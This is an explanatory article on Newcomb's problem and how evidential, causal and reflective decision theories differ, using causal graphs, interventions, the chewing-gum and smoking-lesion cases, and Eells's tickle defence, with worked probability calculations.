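# One's own decision as an event in a causal model: timeless and reflexive decision theory compared with evidential and causal decision theory

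## Newcomb's problem, expected utility and causal graphs

Newcomb's problem is a decision puzzle in which two standard methods for choosing the best act disagree. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99 per cent of past cases has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Nothing the agent does now will change what the box contains.

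The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* brought it to a wider public. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) contains Nozick's report on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve it. Of these readers, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating, or thought the set-up impossible or contradictory.

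Decision theory is the study of which act is best given what an agent believes and wants. A decision theorist starts from a model of what the world might be like, how likely each possibility is, and what each act would lead to. The usual model represents the act but not the deciding that produces it. That omission is hard to ignore in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor made her forecast by studying the agent. Something she found led her to fill the box or leave it empty, and the same thing will lead the agent to take one box or two. This raises the question of whether the agent belongs inside the model, as something with causes and effects, or outside it, as the person using it. The name reflective decision theory covers any theory whose model includes the agent's own deciding as a variable.

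The question also arises in problems without boxes or predictors. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call a problem Newcomblike when the agent's act is evidence about the world beyond what the act causes. Defining this precisely requires a few tools from probability theory and the study of causation.

### Expected utility and conditional probability

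An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if she performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so he should study.

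The student might argue that he shouldn't study, because the effort is wasted if he is going to pass and also wasted if he is going to fail. This is an appeal to dominance. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. The student's argument goes wrong because studying changes how likely the states (passing and failing) are. Dominance reasoning therefore needs some restriction, and much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what that restriction should be.

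The definition of expected utility also doesn't specify what it means for an outcome to be probable "if she performs the act". One reading uses conditional probability. The probability of A conditional on B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and half have heads on both sides, and someone draws one at random and tosses it twice. The probability of heads on the second toss is 3/4. Conditional on heads on the first toss, it rises to 5/6, because heads makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed. The first toss has no effect on the second, but its result is evidence about the second, and conditional probability measures evidence whether or not one event causes the other.

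### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph keeps track of what causes what. It consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph). No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. A worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has only three variables. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, K. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on her way to work, B, and likely to get a migraine, M. She cannot detect it from the inside: she grabs whatever food is at hand and notices no craving. The graph is

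B ← K → M

and she has the deficiency on 20 per cent of days. On those days the chance of a banana is 0.9, and so is the chance of a migraine. On other days both chances are 0.1.

Eating bananas and having migraines are correlated in Cheryl's life, although neither causes the other. She eats a banana on 26 per cent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and about 69 per cent of those are deficiency days. So P(M = 1 | B = 1) is about 0.65, while P(M = 1 | B = 0) is about 0.12.

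The arrows are connected to the probabilities by an assumption called the causal Markov condition: given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of all the other variables except its own effects, direct or remote. In Cheryl's case, once we know whether she has the deficiency, the banana gives no further information about the migraine. Equivalently, the probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, here P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K). A day with deficiency, banana and migraine thus has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162.

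When knowing one variable makes a second uninformative about a third in this way, the first screens off the second from the third. The phrase comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes his theory and gives the usual example of a barometer. Falling mercury is a sign of a coming storm, but not to someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped. Reichenbach also held that whenever two events are correlated and neither causes the other, some common cause explains the correlation and screens one off from the other.

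Whether the Markov condition holds depends on the choice of variables. It can fail when a variable describes a common cause too coarsely. Suppose the severity of Cheryl's deficiency affects both her appetite and her migraine, but K records only whether she is deficient. Eating the banana would then still be some evidence about the migraine after she had learned the value of K. The condition can also fail when variables are not properly distinct. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, X + Y and Y + Z will normally be correlated because both include Y, without any causal link between them. Both failures matter when the variables describe a mind, because it is often unclear how finely to describe a mental state or whether two descriptions refer to separate things.

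Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. Suppose a dietician tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to give Cheryl a banana or make sure she has none. The deficiency no longer affects whether she eats a banana, so the arrow from K to B disappears, while the arrow from K to M stays. Her chance of a migraine is now 0.26 with or without the banana. Judea Pearl, a leading figure in the development of causal models, writes this kind of intervention as do(B = 1), and cutting the arrows is also called surgery. The gap between P(M = 1 | B = 1), which is 0.65, and P(M = 1 | do(B = 1)), which is 0.26, is the part of the correlation that the banana does not cause.

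### The two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. They differ over which of the two probabilities goes into the average. With A for the act, and the sum running over the possible outcomes o:

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | A = a) × U(o)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(A = a)) × U(o)

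As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an evidential agent picks the act with the best news value and a causal agent picks the act with the best causal effect. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine −20. Under the evidential rule, eating the banana scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she abstains. Under the causal rule, eating it scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she eats it. Many philosophers think abstaining is bad advice, because she would enjoy the banana and skipping it would not help prevent a migraine.

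CDT is older than its formulation in graphs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished it from evidential decision theory in 1978, developing a suggestion from a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker. They used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, it would be full". Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about what an agent cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, these versions all lead to the same choice as the graph version.

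The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are as follows.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as utilities, and let the prediction be right with probability 0.99 whichever way the agent chooses. The evidential calculation is then

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

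both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and an EDT agent takes one box. The predictor need not be anything like this good. Many of Gardner's correspondents did the same sum and found that one box comes out ahead once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, hardly better than a coin.

For CDT the act is an intervention, and the contents of the box are not among its effects. The agent therefore uses a single probability, q, that the box is full, and q is the same for both acts:

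one box: 1,000,000q

both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so a CDT agent doesn't need to know q to choose both. If she knows she is the sort of person who takes both, she will put q at about 0.01 and expect about $11,000, the same figure EDT gives. Nozick pointed out, against readers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, that a two-boxer expects to leave with only the $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right. The two sides can therefore agree about how much money each kind of chooser will make, but disagree about whether that is a reason to be one kind or the other *now*, when the box is already full or empty.

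### Nozick's challenge

One-boxers object that the dominance argument repeats the student's mistake. His states were not independent of his acts, and neither are the states "full" and "empty" in Newcomb's problem, at least in the sense that their conditional probabilities differ from one act to the other. On this view, an agent may appeal to dominance only when the states have the same probabilities whichever act she performs. Otherwise she should calculate with conditional probabilities. Nozick formulated this position in his essay, then gave it up because of cases like the following.

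A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S was the father, the son will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. The same gene brings a tendency towards the scholarly life, which neither T nor the mother had. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, though not enormously. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that S was his father. The choice is evidence about who his father was but cannot change it, and becoming an athlete will not make him any less likely to die young. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning fails only where the act influences the state, as studying influences passing.

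The later literature often uses a medical case of the same type from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which introduced one of the main reflective theories. In a first study, about 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with about 10 per cent of those who do not. A second study shows that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the death rates by whether people carry it.

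| | Chew gum | Do not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

The overall figures must be approximate, since no mixture of 89 and 8 per cent can reach 90, and no mixture of 99 and 11 per cent can be as low as 10. The gene causes both the abscesses and the tendency to chew, while chewing slightly protects against the abscesses whether or not a person has the gene. The question is whether an agent who does not know if she has the gene should chew.

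Gibbard and Harper told a similar story about King Solomon and the wives of other men, and many textbooks use a lesion that causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky chose gum because smoking does cause cancer, and readers find it hard to set aside what they know of the world in a thought experiment. The lesion version is convenient because its stakes can match Newcomb's exactly. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and freedom from cancer worth $1,000,000, with a lesion that causes cancer 99 per cent of the time.

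In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to say what difference justifies rejecting the dominant act in Newcomb's problem but, presumably, performing it in the gene cases. The difference cannot be that the act is evidence about the state, because this is true in both. Nor can it be that the agent influences the state in one of them, unless causes can work backwards in time.

He was careful about how much this proved. Finding an easy case that resembles a hard one does not settle the hard one, because whatever makes them differ in difficulty might also be a reason to decide them differently. So a two-boxer who relies on the analogy must also explain why Newcomb's problem feels so much less clear than the choice between scholarship and baseball, if the two really are alike. Most two-boxers have answered that the difference is an illusion. Gibbard and Harper, for instance, remarked in passing that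 Newcomb's problem and Solomon's have the same structure.

Yudkowsky thinks that CDT itself can be used to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the gum problem. Suppose people could bind themselves to a later action, with no chance to reconsider. A CDT agent who knew that the predictor was about to examine her would resolve to take only the opaque box, since the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in it. The same agent would see no point in resolving to avoid gum, because no resolution can change her genes.

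A two-boxer can accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, a causal theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, yet still hold that taking one box is irrational. The resolution comes before the prediction, and the act comes after it. So the argument from resolutions does not show that someone who made no resolution should leave the thousand behind. It does, however, identify a difference in the agent's mind when the predictor examines it, and a model that contains only the act, the prediction and the money has no variable for that difference.

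### The act, the state of mind and the procedure

A causal graph of Newcomb's problem needs such a variable in any case. The act and the prediction are correlated and neither causes the other, so by Reichenbach's principle they should have a common cause. MacDermott and colleagues call it the agent's predisposition, and draw one arrow from it to the decision and one to the prediction. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains. In that version, the predisposition is a physical state of the agent's brain at a particular time. The act of taking one box or both is a separate event that happens later and that the student never sees.

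The last of the recurring problems shows why even this may not be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent runs the same decision procedure as the agent, and both players know it. Each player's payoffs are those in the table for Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the players are programs with identical source code. The agent can see that the code is identical, but she can find out what it does only by deciding whether to cooperate.

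Neither player has examined the other. They are in separate rooms, and changing one player's state of mind would not change the other's. Some shared history no doubt explains how the players came to be alike, but their choices match on this occasion because both are working through the same procedure from the same starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Their circuits may be different and no signal passes between them, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number.

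A procedure in this sense is a rule that leads from beliefs and aims to an act. A state of mind carries out a procedure much as a calculator carries out addition. The state of mind belongs to one agent at one time, but any number of agents, and perhaps a good enough predictor, can carry out the same procedure. The question "what would happen if I took only one box?" can therefore mean different things. The agent may be imagining that her hand moves differently while everything before it stays the same, that she was in a different state of mind when the predictor examined her, or that the procedure has a different output wherever anyone runs it. Only in the first case is it obvious that the contents of the box stay the same.

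## The act as an intervention from outside the model

The dietician who tosses a coin to decide Cheryl's breakfast stands outside the causal graph of Cheryl's bananas and migraines. An agent who follows causal decision theory treats her own act as if it were also set from outside the graph. This is less obviously right when the graph describes the agent's own habits, genes and upbringing.

### Deleting a factor

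A causal graph with its probabilities describes part of the world as an observer might see it. To turn such a graph into a decision model, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, first adds a utility for each complete course of events and divides the variables into action variables, which the agent controls directly, and occurrence variables, which are all the rest. Only acts that the agent has yet to decide on count as action variables, so her past choices are occurrence variables.

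The next step changes the probabilities. Write pa(x) for the values of the direct causes of a variable X. The product that gave the probability of one of Cheryl's days then has the general form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | pa(xₙ))

One of these factors, P(a | pa(a)), is the probability of the act given its causes. To find the probabilities under an intervention, delete that factor and keep the others, putting A = a wherever the act appears among the causes of something else:

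P(x₁, …, xₙ without a | do(A = a)) = the product of P(x | pa(x)) over every variable except A

Pearl calls this the truncated factorisation. Spohn had described essentially the same procedure, without graphs, in a little-noticed German work of 1976. Deleting the factor cuts the arrows into the act but not those out of it, because the factors for its effects still depend on it. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities.

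Conditioning on the act keeps the deleted factor and divides the whole product by P(a). The two sets of probabilities therefore differ by a single ratio:

P(the rest | a) = P(the rest | do(a)) × P(a | pa(a)) / P(a)

The ratio compares how likely the act is given particular causes with how likely it is overall. It is above 1 when those causes make the act more likely and below 1 when they make it less likely. If the causes in the model don't affect how likely the act is, the ratio is always 1, and the evidential and causal rules lead to the same choice.

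### Chewing gum under the two rules

With G for the gene, C for chewing and D for death from an abscess, the full factorisation for the chewing-gum problem is

P(g, c, d) = P(g) × P(c | g) × P(d | g, c)

Yudkowsky's table gives only the last factor, so the calculation needs assumed frequencies. Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 90 per cent of chewers and 10 per cent of non-chewers carry it. Then half the population chews, and the probability of chewing is 0.9 with the gene and 0.1 without it.

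| | Death rate if she chews | Death rate if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 80.9% | 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 19.8% |
| Intervening (CDT) | 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 48.5% | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 55% |

An agent who cares only about surviving will leave the gum alone under EDT and chew it under CDT. The theories recommend different acts because of the ratio, which for someone who chews is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if she has the gene and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, this turns even odds of having the gene into nine to one. CDT deletes the factor for chewing, so the odds stay even, and chewing lowers the death rate by 6.5 points, the average of a ten-point reduction among carriers and a three-point reduction among everyone else.

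A health ministry deciding whether to hand out gum would want the rates in the second row, since a trial that assigned gum at random would find them. EDT can give the same answer, because the ministry's decision is no evidence about anybody's genes. The two rules differ only when a person is deciding for herself whether to chew gum.

Evidence can also fail to reveal a causal connection. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Reuben Stern (2016) imagines that smoking damages the lungs, but that a gene which makes people smoke also protects them from cancer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Smokers and non-smokers then get cancer equally often, so smoking is no evidence of cancer. An evidential agent who enjoys smoking would therefore seem to have no reason to abstain, while a causal agent would still count the damage against smoking.

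In Newcomb's problem, the intervention deletes the factor that links the agent's act to her predisposition, and so to the prediction. A CDT agent therefore assigns the same probability to the box being full for both acts.

### Predicting one's own act

This arithmetic does not explain why an agent should drop a factor that she may know to be accurate. Spohn traces the practice to two principles. According to "no probabilities for acts", a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts among which the agent is choosing. According to "acts are exogenous", those acts have no causes in the model. The second principle follows from the first, because a model that gave an act a cause would have to contain the probability of the act given that cause. Spohn regards the pair as one way of saying what makes a decision theory causal, at least for theories that use ordinary probabilities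 of ordinary events.

He first stated the principle about probabilities in 1977, and thought that nearly all decision theorists accepted it more or less explicitly, apart from Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard evidential theory. An agent who has made up her mind will normally believe that she will do what she intends. But the intention produces this belief, so the belief cannot help her to form the intention. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the same principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

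Both men also relied on the traditional link between probabilities and bets. Suppose an agent would rather not chew gum but would do it for anything over $5. She accepts a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if she chews, because she can then chew and gain $10. She refuses a bet that costs $1 and pays $4 if she chews, because a gain of $3 is not enough to make her chew. If bets measured her beliefs, accepting the first would mean that she thinks chewing at least 90 per cent likely, and refusing the second would mean that she thinks it at most 25 per cent likely. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds, so it seems that no number represents how likely she thinks her own act is.

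Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and was not persuaded. A bet on an agent's own act gives her a new reason to perform it, so it is a poor measure of what she believed before the offer. She may also have a belief about what she will do even if that belief is useless to her in choosing. James Joyce, himself a causal decision theorist, also blamed a mistaken view of how to measure belief. He argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions in order to decide at all, and that these beliefs are unusual because they tend to make themselves true. Becoming convinced that she will chew makes an agent more likely to chew, so she need not fit her belief to earlier evidence about what people like her do.

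Yang Liu and Huw Price replied in 2020 that much of this dispute is verbal. Joyce allows a deliberating agent to have a degree of belief about her act, but doesn't require that belief to fit the evidence, as an outside observer's would have to. On their reading, this freedom is roughly what Levi's side meant by saying that she cannot *predict* the act. That seems right about the psychology, but it leaves open whether an agent who sets aside the evidence about her act may also set aside what the act would tell her about her genes.

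Spohn himself came to doubt the principles as general claims. People routinely predict their own later acts. They know they will brush their teeth tonight and drive on the right tomorrow, and they have more data about themselves than about anyone else. Planning also gives a later act a cause and a probability, as when someone resolves to look for her glasses in the kitchen if they are not in the office. Spohn later built a theory in which acts have causes in the model.

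One can also accept the deleted factor as good information about something other than the decision. A smoker can sensibly ask how likely she is to smoke at the bar tonight if she never makes a decision about it. Stern takes the probabilities for an act in a causal graph to describe this unreflective case. They become awkward only if the graph also gives a probability that she will decide one way or the other. To avoid this, he suggests letting a causal hypothesis cover a set of probability distributions, so that the agent can consider the hypothesis without assigning a particular probability to her own decision.

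### Whether a decision is an intervention

If the graph describes what happens when an agent does not decide, her decision must be an additional factor that acts on the graph. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Meek and Glymour 1994) adds the intervention to the graph as a separate variable, I, with an arrow into the act and no causes in the graph. I has one value for each act it can bring about and another for not intervening, in which case the usual causes determine what happens.

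In the gum problem, chewing now has two separate causes:

G → C ← I

When two unrelated causes have a common effect, called a collider, learning about one cause gives no information about the other unless one already knows whether the effect occurred. An agent who has not yet chewed can therefore treat her intervention as independent of her genes. The probability that she has the gene, given that she intervenes to chew, is still 0.5. If she puts I instead of C into the *evidential* formula, she gets death rates of 48.5 and 55 per cent, so she chews.

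Meek and Glymour inferred that causal and evidential theorists need not disagree about what makes a choice rational. Both can tell the agent to maximise expected utility conditional on what she does. In a passage that Stern (2019) quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Meek and Glymour traced the dispute to "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when people decide. Only the causal theorist believes that a decision is an intervention. Stern points out that Meek and Glymour took no stand on which theorist is right.

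In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Christopher Hitchcock (2015) extended the proposal to agents with crystal balls or time machines. He also defended a more modest use of causal graphs, which he called causal decision metatheory. On this view, anyone discussing a decision problem should draw its graph to make clear what causal structure they assume and exactly what question they are asking.

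The gum problem assumes that the agent can override her genes. Suppose she is unsure whether her decision will be an intervention, and that people who do intervene chew half the time whatever their genes. Her expected death rate conditional on chewing is a mixture of 48.5 per cent if she is intervening and 80.9 per cent if she is not. Conditional on not chewing, the corresponding figures are 55 and 19.8 per cent. Chewing is better for her only if she is more than about 90 per cent sure that she is intervening. This is a demanding standard for somebody whose only special knowledge is that nine out of ten chewers carry the gene. Stern thinks an agent can reasonably be partly confident that she is intervening, and that Meek and Glymour's advice is not general enough for such an agent.

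Newcomb's problem makes the difficulty worse. If a choice were an intervention, it would be independent of the prediction, and the predictor could do no better than chance. But the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent has no reason to think herself an exception. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, suggests that a two-boxer could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should be confident that she is not really choosing, but should ignore the cases in which she is not and do what would be best if she were.

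This response is consistent, but its advice is for a situation that the description of Newcomb's problem makes very unlikely, so it leaves open what to do in the situation described. A one-boxer can accept the whole analysis and still say that her own advice is for the people who actually face the boxes.

If an agent were certain that she was not intervening, every other value of I would also have probability zero, and conditioning on any of those values would, by the usual definition, require dividing by zero. Stern argues that Meek and Glymour come close to assuming such certainty, because they treat interventions as merely hypothetical. Their rule would then no longer be Jeffrey's, which compares acts by what is likely if the agent actually performs them. Franz Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the view that the probabilities after an intervention can be understood as conditional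 probabilities of a certain kind. Even if he is right, that would not show that an agent's decision is the kind of event to condition on.

### When the agent is unsure of the causal facts

Meek and Glymour's argument assumes that decisions are interventions and that an agent who believes two things are causally unconnected will treat them as independent in her own probabilities. Stern gives a counterexample to the second assumption. Two meteorologists each forecast the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.4. Both regard the events as independent, and you think the two forecasters are equally likely to be right.

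Your probability of bad air in Shanghai is therefore 0.6. On the day, you see rain in New Orleans. The pessimist is now twice as likely to be right as the optimist, so your probability of bad air rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. It rises because the rain is evidence about whom to believe, not because the rain affects the air in Shanghai.

An intervention, too, can be evidence for an outcome it does not affect. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers an agent who gives equal credence to two hypotheses about the chances. On one, an intervention to smoke and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9; on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, yet conditional on the intervention, the agent's probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If she maximised conditional expected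 utility, she would smoke because of a correlation that no causal theorist thinks she should act on.

Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this. It builds on a formula of David Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. Lewis's hypotheses are maximally specific, and Joyce objected that they are too rich for a human being to consider. Stern replaces each with a causal graph together with its probabilities, covering only variables that matter to the decision and their common causes. With K for such a causal hypothesis, C(K) for the agent's confidence in it, and V for the value she expects if it is true,

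expected utility of a = Σ C(K) × V(do(A = a), K)

The weights C(K) are the same for every act, so the agent does not rate an act higher for being evidence for a pleasant hypothesis.

The formula also helps an agent who doubts the causal story. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in the gene explanation, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that gum causes the abscesses and the gene is irrelevant. On the second hypothesis, her risk of death would equal the raw death rate, which is 80.9 per cent if she chews and 19.8 per cent if she does not. Her risk across both hypotheses is 0.7 × 48.5 + 0.3 × 80.9, about 58 per cent, if she chews, and 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 19.8, about 44 per cent, if she does not. She should therefore not chew, on purely causal grounds. The textbook verdict that a causal agent chews holds only if she is nearly certain of the gene explanation.

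### How likely a free choice must be

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the simpler idea that everyone should maximise conditional expected utility. The meteorologists posed a problem for this idea because they disagreed about the chance of rain. If they had agreed, the rain would not have been evidence about which of them was right. Likewise, if every causal hypothesis gives the agent's intervention the same chance, her choice cannot be evidence for one hypothesis over another.

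One way to guarantee this is to require that an agent know the chance of each of her options, whatever it is, a condition Stern calls Chance Transparency. Under a stronger condition, Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all the options have equal chances. This is close to the opposite of the principle that acts have no probabilities, but the motivation is similar, since both reflect the idea that nothing outside the agent should already incline her towards one act.

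Stern prefers the stronger condition because of agents who already know something about the effects of their choice. Suppose that an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking and a genetic disorder can each cause low weight, and the disorder is much more dangerous. She would find smoking unpleasant. But given the oracle's prediction, intervening to smoke would provide a less dangerous explanation for the low weight and so lower the probability that the baby has the disorder. Conditional expected utility therefore gives her a reason to take up smoking, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

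Chance Transparency does not help here, since she might know exactly how likely she is to smoke given the oracle's message. Chance Indifference does help, because the message makes one option more likely than the other, so her choice is no longer genuine. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern had proposed that such an agent treat what she has learned as if something outside the graph had caused it. The woman would then suppose that the baby will be underweight for some unrelated reason. Smoking would not explain the low weight, so she would have no reason to start.

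*Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow, 2022) argues for a version of causal decision theory on which knowledge of the future poses no new threat, so such cases would not require new machinery. Stern's approach is harder to accept for more ordinary decisions. People's characters, habits and genes make some options likelier than others, and Stern concedes that it may seem too strict to deny that these are real choices. He says that Chance Indifference would solve all of Meek and Glymour's problems at once, but leaves open whether it is true.

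Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, instead ask when a decision maker's knowledge would justify treating actions as interventions. They begin with models that assign a distribution of outcomes to each action and make no further causal assumptions. They then look for conditions, especially symmetries, that would provide this justification.

### Causal decision theory without interventions

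Schwarz thinks that causal theorists should stop identifying acts with interventions. An intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the act that is independent of its other causes in the model, and there may be no such cause. Suppose that an agent's predisposition completely determines whether she takes one box or two, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because the predictor cannot observe all of that predisposition. Then no independent cause of the act remains. The agent still has to decide, as does a robot whose program determines everything it does.

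Where independent causes do exist, they may have nothing to do with what the agent believes or wants. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles could make her hand take one box regardless of her predisposition. These fluctuations would satisfy the definition of an intervention, but she has no control over them. She would learn nothing about the merits of taking one box by considering what to expect if her muscles twitched.

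His solution is to keep the hypotheses in Stern's formula and drop the do(). In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, and the agent conditions on the ordinary act within each. Taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000 on either hypothesis, and the weights do not change with the act, so she takes both. In the gum problem, the hypotheses are that she has the gene and that she lacks it. Weighting them equally gives 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 for chewing and 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 for abstaining, the same sums as deleting a factor gave.

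This is essentially the causal decision theory that Lewis and Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, with causal models supplying the hypotheses. It recommends two-boxing and chewing without assuming that the agent is outside the causal order. A causal theorist who adopts it can let the act have causes in the model, including what happens in the agent's mind before she acts.

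## One's own motives and inclinations as evidence

If the harmful gene makes people chew gum by making them crave it, a person who feels the craving has evidence that she carries the gene before she decides whether to chew, and chewing adds no further evidence. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells used this argument to defend evidential decision theory. He agreed with causal theorists that an agent should chew the gum and take both boxes, and argued that an evidential agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will do the same.

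Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the name with an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in that box, so she takes both boxes. The tickle screens off the contents from the act. Ordinary agents feel no such tickle, but Eells thought that a reflective agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. A proposition describing those beliefs and desires is called a metatickle.

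### Eells's argument

The defence has four premises:

1. A common cause explains why the act and the state are correlated.
2. This cause leads a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
3. The agent believes that the cause works in this way.
4. When she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

She must also believe that the common cause does not interfere with her rule for choosing. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023), Eells thought that whatever made her rational, such as her training, would overwhelm any such influence.

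In the chewing-gum problem, let T stand for the beliefs and desires that the agent finds in herself. The graph is

D ← G → T → C

with a further arrow from C to D, because chewing gives slight protection. The gene reaches the act only through T, so once T is known the gene makes no difference to the probability of chewing:

P(chew | T, gene) = P(chew | T, no gene)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. Given T, chewing is therefore no evidence about the gene:

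P(gene | T, chew) = P(gene | T, abstain)

Suppose that, with very few exceptions, people chew gum if and only if they crave it. With the frequencies assumed earlier, about 90 per cent of people with the craving have the gene, compared with about 10 per cent of people without the craving. The death rates are then roughly as follows.

| | Chew | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| No craving | 16.1% | 19.8% |

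Chewing is better in both rows, and an agent who knows which row she is in will chew under either theory. The simple evidential calculation compared 80.9 per cent with 19.8 per cent. That sets a chewer who has the craving against an abstainer who lacks it, and no agent who knows whether she has the craving is choosing between those two. (The few exceptions matter. If the craving settled the act completely, one of the acts in each row would have probability zero, and conditioning on it would make no sense.)

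Spohn draws Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem with a hidden cause, X, behind both the prediction and the decision:

prediction ← X → beliefs, desires and intention → act

An agent who is aware of the middle variable learns nothing more about X from her act. She gives the box the same probability of being full for both acts, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Spohn accepts this reasoning for this graph, but he replies that the decision itself may be the common cause, in which case taking one box is the rational choice. Timeless decision theory also uses screening off, and it too favours taking one box.

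Eells's derivation also assumes that the common cause screens off its effects from each other, which can fail when a variable describes the cause too coarsely. Eells and Sober later defended evidential theory without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

### Agents who do not know their own motives

Cheryl's potassium deficiency makes her grab a banana without any noticeable craving. She has no tickle to reason from, so if she follows EDT she will still skip the banana to avoid the bad news. David Lewis raised a general objection based on such cases in 1981. As Huttegger reports, Lewis granted that Newcomb's problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person may choose partly because of something other than her beliefs and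 desires, or may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts.

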